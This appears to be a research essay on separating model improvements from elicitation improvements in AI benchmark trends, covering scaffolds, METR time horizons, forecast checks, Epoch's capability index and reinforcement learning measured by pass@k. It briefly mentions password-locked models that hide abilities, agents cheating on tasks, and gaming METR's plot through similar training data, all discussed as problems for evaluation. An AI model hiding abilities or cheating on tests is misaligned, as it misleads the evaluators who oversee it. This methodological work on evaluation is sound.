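The best score at each date is the right series for finding when people could first use AI for something, such as a dangerous task, but it is a poor guide to what caused a jump in scores. The other four designs all require new tests.

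### Why one method for everyone isn't neutral

The simple scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues used for all 17 models allowed 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task, and deleted the oldest messages when a model's context window filled up. A 50-message limit doesn't affect a model that gets stuck after ten, but it may cut off a stronger model halfway through a long repair. The scaffold also differed slightly between models, because only those without built-in tool calling got a worked demonstration in the prompt. That could matter, since GPT-4 Turbo did worse on SWE-bench Lite without a demonstration.

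A fixed method designed around the weaknesses of old models favours those models. Solved examples, for instance, helped the models of 2022 but lowered Mathstral's score. A method can also favour new models by relying on abilities that older ones lack, such as reading very long prompts. METR reports in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) that it first developed its Triframe scaffold for o1-preview and considers it mostly optimised for reasoning models. A chart that used Triframe throughout might therefore exaggerate the jump when reasoning models arrived.

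The simplest safeguard is to plot the series twice, once with a method from before the suspected jump and once with a method from after it. On CORE-Bench, the best Anthropic model's score fell 9 points in one scaffold and rose 36 points in the other, so plotting both would show that neither series could be trusted alone.

### Two forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues published their SWE-bench Verified forecasts in February 2025, so it is now possible to compare them with what happened. They forecast in two steps. They first fitted a straight line to the ratings of the best models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies and pick the one they prefer. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert ratings into benchmark scores:

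rating = c × release date + d

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a × rating + b)))

They had tried six forecasting methods on 38 earlier models. This method came second, with a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for the best models. Some test periods were only two months long, so the tests gave little evidence about how well it would do over a year.

For the start of 2026, they forecast 54% with their simple scaffold ("low elicitation") and 87% with the best public scaffolds ("high elicitation"). The 87% forecast was somewhat high. A forum user, tdko, in *tdko's shortform*, put the record at about 75% when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an average of 80.8% over 25 trials for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. That is about six points below the forecast, a month after the target date. The forecast that scores would reach 90% around March 2026, with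 an interval running to September 2027, looks reasonable, since Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% by 1 September 2026.

The 54% prediction is harder to check because it applies to one particular scaffold. But the same forecast did not reach 90% until January 2028, and Opus 5 scored 97% with Mini-SWE-agent, which is also a simple scaffold. Unless Mini-SWE-agent is much better than the scaffold Pimpale and colleagues built, the low-elicitation forecast was at least sixteen months too slow. Some of the 97% may reflect memorised solutions, in which case the forecast underestimated real ability by less.

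The forecasts seem to have gone wrong because extending both curves amounted to predicting that elaborate scaffolds would matter more as models improved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of solving a task were 3.3 times as high in the best public scaffold (a 62.2% success rate) as in the simple one (33%), and the two forecasts for January 2026 imply a ratio of 5.7. But newer models seem to do in a simple loop much of what older models needed an elaborate scaffold to do. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that they fitted almost all their curves to models from before reasoning training, and that progress might be faster than they forecast.

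A fixed-method series can be a fair measure of past models and still give a bad forecast. If developers train the benefits of a good scaffold into the model, scores in the simple scaffold will rise to match the best scores from any scaffold.

### Equal effort instead of equal methods

When METR measures time horizons, it instead lets the scaffold vary and tries to make a reasonable effort with each model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try the model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run it on a separate, larger test set, with six attempts at each task and about 1,000 attempts in all. They check whether the model cheated and whether it had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

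The two sets of tasks should be kept separate because a team that tuned its scaffold on the test itself could raise the score without finding anything that works elsewhere. In its 2024 guidelines, METR also suggested a rule for when to stop tuning. The team should continue until it has dealt with every major kind of failure, or until it has dealt with the five biggest and new kinds are appearing. It should then declare that it knows of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team would later try to beat the score.

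The guidelines also recommended trying the whole procedure on a familiar model such as GPT-4, and perhaps on a "password-locked" model, one trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Since the tester knows the ability is there, failing to find it would show that the procedure isn't good enough.

In practice, evaluators have not put equal effort into every model. METR spent roughly one workday on tuning for each of a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models, less than for some earlier models, and said that much better scaffolds for them might exist. Token budgets have also differed, from 2 million per attempt for some of those models to 32 million for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The budgets probably matter less than the tuning. When METR plotted GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's performance against the tokens it had used, the gains beyond 5 million were modest.

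METR's figures are best read as lower bounds on what models could do with better elicitation. After testing o1-preview and o1-mini, METR said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and acknowledged that another scaffold might raise it. METR tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which did worse, with an estimated time horizon of less than an hour on a slightly different set of tasks. It also relied on OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

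Marking decisions changed the estimate more than any alternative scaffold METR tried. Removing seven faulty tasks raised it by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting successful cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. Removing the faulty tasks also raised GPT-5's time horizon by 28%, so that correction would hardly change the comparison between the two models.

A benchmark score is a lower bound only in the sense that better elicitation could raise it. In the same report, METR treats benchmark results as rough *upper* bounds on what agents can do in real work, because agents rarely do as well in messy settings as on tidy tasks. A model can therefore have more ability than a test has shown and still be less useful at work than its score suggests.

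A model's score is a lower bound on what it can do, but the difference between two models' scores can overstate the real gain. Suppose an old model scores 40 but could have scored 50 with better elicitation, while a new one scores 60 and could have scored 62. The measured gain is 20 points and the real one is 12. Spending equal effort on elicitation helps only if it leaves both models about equally far from their best. A team that spends a week on a model in 2026 will also know methods that nobody knew in 2023, so even with equal effort, the measured trend includes some progress in methods unless the team retests its older models.

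### Retesting old models

When a developer withdraws a model that was available only over the internet, outsiders can no longer test new methods on it. They can still retest models with published weights. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested about 2,400 such models released between April 2024 and March 2026, using the same procedure as a public leaderboard that had closed in March 2025.

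The test may also be unfair to old models. Once a benchmark is public, later models can train on its questions, which models trained earlier could not have done. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that even without the questions, a company could use METR's published task descriptions to create similar training material. If that happened, retesting an old model with the best new methods would still leave a gap that looked like greater ability in the newer model.

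Writing new questions helps, but someone then has to run the old models on them too. According to a reply in a discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, METR retested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the updated tasks, and also ran o3 and o4-mini on the original ones so that it could add both models to the existing trend line. Without such an overlap, the effect of changing the test can be mistaken for a change in the models.

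Zhang, Jin and colleagues checked indirectly whether test questions had leaked into models' training data. A model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, is a good predictor of its score on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics contest. Only models released after the contest was held in February 2025 could have trained on its questions. If many had, they should do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. Across 90 models, the later ones did slightly better than predicted, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The check can't rule out a small leak or detect training on MATH-500 itself, which was public before any of these models came out.

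### Replaying prompts on another model

The most informative design is a grid that tests every model with every method, because only a grid directly measures the interaction between model and method. It also requires the most attempts. At METR's rate of about 1,000 attempts per evaluation, testing ten models in five scaffolds would take about 50,000. But a grid can be as small as two models and two methods.

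Jahani, Manning and colleagues (*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, 2025) ran a grid of this size with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 and its successor, DALL-E 3. In December 2023 they randomly assigned online participants to a model without telling them which. Each participant had up to 25 minutes and at least ten prompts to reproduce one of 15 target images. Participants earned $4, plus an $8 bonus if their best image was in the top fifth. After exclusions, the data covered 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts. A program scored each prompt by how closely its images matched the target, averaged over ten images.

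People using DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than people using DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on a similarity scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To find out how much of the improvement came from the prompts, the researchers ran each group's prompts on the other group's model. The table shows gains compared with DALL-E 2 running its own users' prompts.

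| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Giving the old prompts to the new model produced 51% of the gain, and Jahani and colleagues attribute about 48% to better prompts. (The shares don't sum to 100% because they come from separate statistical estimates.) But this calculation changes the model first. If the prompts change first, they add only 0.0020, or 12% of the gain, and the new model accounts for the other 88%. Averaging the two orders attributes about 30% of the gain to the prompts.

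Even the 12% may be noise, since the improvement on DALL-E 2 was not statistically significant (p = 0.56). The longer prompts helped the new model but did little or nothing for the old one, so half the gain came from prompting only for someone who already has DALL-E 3.

A second experiment, in the summer of 2025, gave a very different split. In it, 1,857 participants designed logos for imaginary organisations, such as a family-owned brewery in Vermont. A language model judged nearly 21 million pairs of logos, and the researchers turned its choices into quality scores. The new model accounted for 93% of the gain and the new prompts for 7%, which was not statistically significant. The new prompts didn't help DALL-E 2 here either. These scores are less reliable than those for copying, because people who judged a sample of the pairs often disagreed with one another.

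The gap between 48% and 7% is a good reason not to apply one task's share to another. Jahani and colleagues think that prompts matter more when there is a fixed target to aim for, which seems plausible, but two tasks are not enough to establish it.

The experiment also measured the effect of a method that users hadn't chosen. By default, OpenAI's service had GPT-4 rewrite each prompt before passing it to DALL-E 3. The researchers mostly suppressed this for the main comparison but left it on for a third group. In the copying task, rewriting removed 58% of the new model's advantage. A tester who didn't know about the rewriting would have blamed DALL-E 3 for the loss. The researchers also generated the original images again when they replayed the prompts several weeks later, in case the models had changed without announcement.

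These models were image generators, and the participants were ordinary people who adapted their prompts for less than half an hour. So the shares can't be applied to language models or to scaffolds that took months to build. But the replay is easy to adapt to them. An analyst can run both last year's and this year's scaffolds on both years' models and publish all four scores.

### Does last year's limit still hold?

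An analyst looking for a trend break needs to predict what the new models would have scored if the earlier trend had continued. Zhang, Jin and colleagues made such predictions from the computing power used in pre-training. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of models from one period. The curve was meant to lie above 98% of the scores at each level of compute. They then counted how many models from the next period fell below it. The first period ended in June 2024, and the other three were the quarters that followed.

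On four of the benchmarks, which cover knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. That margin is loose, because it allows 4% of models to beat the curve, twice the intended share. The curves failed clearly on the hardest MATH problems, and to a lesser extent on a test of following instructions, because too many models from the second period beat the curve from the first. The roughly 2,400 newly tested models gave a similar result, with most of the exceptions on MATH.

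Zhang, Jin and colleagues also estimate that, for a model with 13 billion parameters, the best attainable score on the hard MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. These are values from a fitted curve rather than scores of particular models, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

New prompting by testers can't explain the shift in mathematics, because every model went through the same test procedure. Larger training runs alone can't explain it either, because the curves already account for pre-training compute. The remaining explanations include better training data, better post-training and practice on similar problems. All of these change the model, but the test doesn't show whether they added new ability or made existing ability easier to reach with a standard prompt.

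Zhang, Jin and colleagues also reduced the amount of testing needed by choosing models according to how much each would help to estimate the curve. They got almost the same curves with about 20% of the full testing budget, and 5% was enough on two benchmarks. Their procedure selects models rather than methods, so it may save less on a grid that includes both.

### What published papers leave out

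Analysts who can't run their own tests depend on other people's reports, which are usually incomplete. In the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, only 2.2% of abstracts on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on, compared with 21.2% of full texts. Among papers whose model could use tools, 5.6% reported on tool use. Prompting strategy was reported most often, at 71.9%.

One missing setting can spoil a comparison in a trend analysis. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to their model. The rate rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% for those from early 2026. About 28% of medical papers gave a test date, compared with 5% of papers on coding.

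The audit covers applied research, much of it medical, and only the quarter of papers whose full text the researchers could process. Specialist evaluators may well report more. But Gringras and Salahshoor had the same problem with SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-documented benchmarks. They tried to show how nine downgrades, such as removing tools or reasoning, would lower Opus 4.6's score from 80.8% to about 10%. They found direct measurements for only three of the downgrades, and in all three the model changed along with the setting. They had to estimate the other six from the nearest published comparisons.

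A proposed 13-item checklist for future papers would help later analysts a good deal, but it can't recover settings that nobody wrote down.

### A procedure for analysts

An analyst who suspects a jump could work through the following steps.

1. **Record the dates and settings.** For each score, write down when training ended (if known), when the developer released the model, when someone first described the method, when the test took place and when the score came out. Note the exact model version, scaffold, tools, reasoning setting, token budget, number of attempts and marking program. Where a date is missing, enter the earliest and latest possible dates.

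2. **Fill in a small grid.** Take at least one model from before the suspected jump and one from after it, and run both with an old method and a new one. Adding a still older model shows whether the new method would have changed the earlier trend too. Repeat the runs, because single attempts can make a difference of a few points look meaningful.

3. **Plot three series.** Draw the as-reported, fixed-method and retrospective series on the same axes. Draw the fixed-method series once for each method in the grid.

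4. **Test each series for a break.** One way is to fit

   ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T)

   where the score is a proportion, t is the date, T is the suspected date of the break, and D is 0 before T and 1 from then on. A clear value of c indicates a level shift, and a clear value of d indicates a slope change. The analyst should choose T for some outside reason, such as a model's release. Picking the date where the chart looks most dramatic makes it too easy to find a break.

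5. **Report the interaction.** Publish all four scores in the grid and the split between model and method in both orders. For the image-copying experiment, that means saying that prompting accounted for between 12% and 48% of the gain.

6. **Give ranges for the date and the size of the jump.**

The fourth step needs more data than analysts often have. METR (2026) puts the error bars on its time horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, though they are somewhat narrower for comparisons between models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's result was consistent with time horizons doubling every seven months and also with doubling every four. With errors that large, one new model isn't enough to show a change in slope, and several might not be enough either.

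If the series do give clear results, the combination helps to identify the cause:

| As-reported | Fixed-method | Retrospective | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break | No break | No break | A new method raised the record |
| Break | Break at the same date | Break at the same date | A new model was better |
| Break | Varies with the method | Earlier break | An older model already had much of the ability |
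| No break | Break | No break | The fixed method suits newer models |

These are only the most likely explanations. If a fixed method fails to bring out the new model's ability, the trend will show no break even if the model is much better, so it helps to use two fixed methods.

The range of possible dates runs from the release of the oldest model that might have achieved the score to the score's first publication. For AI passing the expert level on MMLU, that is from March 2023, when OpenAI released the original GPT-4, to December, when Google announced Gemini Ultra's score. There is good evidence for November, the date of the GPT-4 version that Microsoft used. Gemini Ultra added between zero and 3.6 points to the record, depending on whether GPT-4's score with the later method counts. Testing the March version of GPT-4 with Microsoft's full method could settle the date if the model passed.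 If it failed, March would be less likely but still possible.

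## Was the acceleration of 2024 a change in models or in elicitation?

The evidence so far suggests that the acceleration came mostly from changes in the models. Scores on several measures of AI capability began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, the year OpenAI released the first reasoning models. No prompting method discovered that year seems able to explain the acceleration. But reasoning models also use far more computation per question, which is partly a matter of elicitation, and only scattered retests show how much older models could have gained from extra computation.

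### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a trend break in four measures. One was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. The others were METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models must write programs to solve.

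Most benchmarks become too easy within one to three years, so Epoch AI has to stitch many of them together to cover a longer period. The mathematics index does this with a standard formula from educational testing, and the ECI works along similar lines:

chance that model i gets question j right = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Both scales put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The formula has no term for the elicitation method, so a better prompt raises θᵢ just as a better model would.

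Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure: a single straight line, a line with at most one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that rise at increasing rates. The most extreme of these five is a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the models released before a cut-off date, measured how badly it predicted the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test. The first cut-off was June 2024 for the ECI and January 2024 for the time horizon.

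Two separate lines described the data best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started above the old trend and then improved two to three times as fast, so the break changed both the level and the slope.

Several of the upward curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the data can't rule out a more gradual acceleration. Epoch AI also divided the models into two groups with hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 would not have known the distinction was about to matter.

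WeirdML is the closest of the four to a fixed-method series, because every model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't trained their models for such a restricted setting. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The WeirdML result is a reason to doubt that the acceleration was general, but it's weak evidence that better elicitation caused the break elsewhere.

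The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. Progress on tasks that are harder to mark may not have sped up as much.

Epoch AI's updated ECI figures from September 2026 show that the best score had risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 points a year among the others. On 12 September 2024, when o1-preview and o1-mini came out, the fitted line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for the others was at 132.6. The gap of about 4.7 points equals nine months of progress at the slower rate.

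### Did scores speed up before reasoning models existed?

An earlier estimate by Epoch AI put the acceleration in April 2024 on the ECI and in October 2024 on METR's time horizon. The ECI rose by about 8 points a year before the acceleration and about 15 after it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model five months after April, so if the April date is right, reasoning models can't have started the acceleration.

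A forum analyst got a similar date from METR's data. The analyst took the models that had set a record when they came out, converted their time horizons to logarithms, and compared a single straight line with two joined ones. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst used the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra complexity:

BIC = n × ln(squared error ÷ n) + k × ln(n)

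Here n is the number of models, the squared error is summed over all of them, and k is the number of values the fit can adjust. A lower result is better, and the two-piece line had the lowest. The analyst then refitted the lines thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The median date of the break was late April 2024, and half the dates fell between late February and early May.

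Readers had two main objections. One, with years of experience of such fits, warned that the position of the bend tends to be unstable. The resampling partly supports this, since 5% of the dates fell at or before the start of 2023. Another thought the penalty for the second line was arbitrary and preferred to start with explicit odds for and against a break.

The spring date has a more basic problem. Two joined lines can bend, but they can't jump. If the real break included a step in September, the joined lines may have to bend months earlier to be high enough by then. Epoch AI's two ECI lines give an idea of how large this error could be:

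time from crossing to September 2024 = 4.7 ÷ (14.2 − 6.4) = 0.6 years

The trend line for reasoning models, extended backwards, meets the line for non-reasoning models in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning models existed. A fit that requires its line segments to join could therefore put the break in spring even if nothing unusual happened until September.

But the acceleration seems to have begun before September. In Epoch AI's table, the best non-reasoning score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the following year, to GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year combines a flat year with one nearly as fast as the reasoning trend. On these figures, reasoning models brought a clear step up in scores, but much of the change in slope had already begun without them.

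The flat year may not be real. GPT-4's score of 126 has a 90% interval from 121 to 130, so it could easily be too high. Starting the trend with GPT-4, which was well ahead of its rivals, also makes later progress look slow.

Forum participants proposed several explanations for an early break. Some suspected that developers had already been using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers before they released models that visibly reasoned, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at programming for its time. Others suggested cleaner training data, or more data about software. The analyst ruled out training on human ratings of replies, because OpenAI had been doing that since 2022.

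A reader asked for separate lines for models that reason step by step by default and models that don't. The analyst drew them, thought they were good evidence that such reasoning caused the change, and added that developers might have expanded reinforcement learning at the same time. All of these proposals are about how developers train models, rather than about a prompt that outsiders discovered in spring 2024.

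### What each explanation predicts

Epoch AI warns that its division into reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't clean. Within a few months, developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning, and models began to write out long reasoning and use more computing to answer each question. Reinforcement learning changes the model, but the other two are partly elicitation, because a tester can also tell an older model to write out its steps or let it try a question many times.

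These causes would leave different traces:

| Main cause | Older models when retested | Timing across developers |
|---|---|---|
| A prompting method open to everyone | Make up much of the difference | All gain at about the same time |
| More computing per question | Make up some of it, if they can use longer answers or repeated tries | All gain once testers pay for it |
| New training | Stay well behind | Each gains when it adopts the training |

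The known prompting methods are too old to fit the first row. Step-by-step prompting and majority voting were both published by 2022. They could have produced a break in 2024 only if testers had not used them on earlier models.

Some relevant tests exist, and they favour a change in the models. On medical exam questions, o1-preview beat GPT-4 with Medprompt, though Medprompt is only one way to use extra computing. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that performance rose on hard mathematics problems, and a new prompt can't explain that rise. METR's null result for Claude Code and Codex also makes it less likely that better scaffolds produced the trend, though it covers only two recent models.

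Epoch AI's September data allow a rough comparison of reasoning models with ordinary models from the same family:

| Ordinary model | ECI | Reasoning model | ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 136.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 |

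The DeepSeek and Qwen differences are slightly larger than the 4.7-point step in the overall trend, while the Gemini difference is small enough to be noise. The models in each pair came out within about six weeks of each other, so a new generation of larger models probably doesn't explain the differences. But each reasoning model was trained differently and wrote longer answers, so comparing the pairs doesn't separate the effect of training from that of answer length. It also doesn't show whether the training created new abilities or made existing ones easier to use.

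Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an August 2025 estimate that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the 2017 design that underlies most language models.

The timing across developers also suggests that the acceleration came from new training rather than new prompting. OpenAI's best ECI score rose by less than 3 points in the 17 months from GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Five weeks later, o1-mini scored 7.6 points higher. Anthropic's jump came in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model, scored 7.5 points higher than the previous Claude. A public prompting method would have been available for both companies' models from the same day, so it would probably have raised their scores at about the same time.

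### Did the testers use the same methods throughout?

None of the three measures that accelerated uses a completely fixed method. For the ECI, Epoch AI's earlier table lists o1 and GPT-5 with reasoning set to "high" and GPT-5.2 with "xhigh". Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 32,000. These settings seem intended to get strong results from each model, but they don't give every model the same amount of computation. Older models such as GPT-4 had no such setting.

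The methods are even less uniform for the oldest models. The earlier ECI analysis went back to December 2021 and included PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, which their developers never released. Outsiders couldn't run new tests on them, so the scores must come from the developers. Epoch AI warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. The September 2026 update leaves those years out and still finds a break, so old developer-reported scores can't fully explain the break.

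METR measured all of its time horizons itself, but it used more than one scaffold, and one of them, Triframe, may have favoured the reasoning models. However, METR dates each model by its release, even when it tested the model much later. GPT-2, for example, came out before METR existed. Later testing gave some old models the benefit of newer methods, which should reduce the distortion.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* doesn't specify whether the non-reasoning models were prompted to reason step by step. If they had to answer immediately, part of the jump would come from comparing models that wrote out their reasoning with models that didn't. This probably matters little in mathematics for models released in 2024, since many of them wrote out their working unprompted. It could matter more on multiple-choice tests, where a tester can easily ask for just the letter of the answer.

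The ECI and the time horizon also do not independently confirm each other. Benchmark designers tend to write new questions that current models nearly solve, and those questions may increasingly reward long chains of reasoning. Both measures could then rise faster because the tests had changed. One critic who raised this possibility still expected the acceleration to appear under most changes to the ECI's formula.

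A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could tell several models from 2023 and early 2024 to reason step by step, give them as many tries or tokens as o1 used, and recalculate their ECI scores. Many older models can't write answers of that length, so the test would also need majority voting. If the new scores removed most of the 4.7-point step, the September jump would look mainly like a change in elicitation, though the slope since then would need its own explanation.

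### A second acceleration at Anthropic

The question came up again in November 2026, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 instead of 2.

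The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial guide, describes AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This result depends a good deal on how the data are analyzed. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of handling the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

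METR offered two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low because Anthropic tested its older models with weaker methods, some of the apparent acceleration would have come from better elicitation. Other factors, such as gaps in the benchmark data, could also have lowered the scores.

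As in 2024, it is hard to distinguish a step from a change in slope. Anthropic had earlier calculated that Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a larger line of models, scored 5.8 AECI points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which is about five months of extra progress. Opus 4.7, released later, was only a point above the same trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted the data quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single step, but argues that the unreleased models METR added rule this out. Adding them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

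*nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposed in November 2026 that the two accelerations were the same event at different companies. The 2024 break in the ECI was mainly OpenAI's, and the slope of Anthropic's trend roughly doubled only in late 2025. If Anthropic was just later to use reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale, there is less reason to attribute its speed-up to AI systems helping with research.

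The public ECI scores partly support this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But Anthropic's step came earlier, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. For nostalgebraist to be right, the later change would have to come from using much more of the same kind of training, not from its introduction.

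According to Lorica's summary, METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation could still be partly right. AI assistance and better elicitation can also overlap, since a company can use its models to improve scaffolds as well as to train their successors.

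The headline ratio doesn't show how much of the gain came from elicitation. In the description of its access that Mowshowitz quotes, METR mentions data on pre-training, reinforcement learning, training compute and benchmark scores, plus interviews and forecasts, but not retests of Anthropic's older models with current scaffolds. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up competitors. METR could take that evidence into account, but outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

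Pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, doesn't depend on prompts or scaffolds. OpenAI published the trend in its models' loss in November 2026, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. An analyst could check whether loss departed from its trend when the ECI did. If it didn't, better pre-training would be an unlikely cause of the break, but reinforcement learning and elicitation would both still be possible causes, because loss measures neither.

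## Does training on reasoning create abilities or draw out existing ones?

Reinforcement learning for reasoning starts from a base model, which has not yet had such training, and rewards correct answers, making successful attempts more likely. This could teach the model to solve problems it never could before, or it could mainly lead the model to do unprompted what a good elicitation method would already have got from it. In the second case, part of the jump in scores since 2024 reflects abilities that the earlier base models already had.

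A retrospective series would then move that part back to the base model's release. The shift may be small. DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and released it about a month after V3, so even a method that got all of R1's ability out of V3 would move that jump back by only about a month. The jump would move further only if older base models had the ability too.

### Counting many attempts

Researchers often look for hidden ability by letting a model try the same problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

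pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. Training raises this to 90% on six of the problems but lowers it to zero on the other four. Averaged over the ten problems, the results are:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 8 | 34% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer. But the base model had some chance of solving all ten problems, and training made it reliable on six but unable to solve the other four.

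In practice researchers don't know p, so they draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n.

A high pass@k doesn't mean a user could get that score, because someone still has to pick out the correct attempt. Majority voting, for instance, picked the wrong answer for many of the problems that Minerva solved at least once.

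### Do base models catch up?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. For mathematics they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, plus Llama-3.1-8B. With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher on all six mathematics benchmarks, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was much the same for programming and visual problems.

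In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training helps models find solutions more efficiently but doesn't give them new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, did raise pass@k even at large k.

Two smaller studies point to the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, though this is less striking because it already solved them 23.5% of the time with a single attempt. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, and its trained version solved 19 of those same 20.

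The obvious objection is that getting a right answer in many attempts proves little if the answer can be guessed. Someone who picks at random from 30 possible answers has an 89% chance of hitting the right one within 64 tries. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) used a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, and the untrained model got every problem right at least once within 8,192 attempts.

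Dragoi and colleagues suggest counting only the problems that a model solves in at least a set share of its attempts. Across five kinds of mathematics problem, the untrained model solved 14.9% of problems at least one time in five, compared with 22.7% after standard reinforcement learning. When they required success four times in five, the figures were 1.1% and 12.0%. These results confirm that training makes models more reliable, which Yue and colleagues don't dispute. But either threshold would miss an ability that shows up one time in ten, and a better prompt might bring out such an ability.

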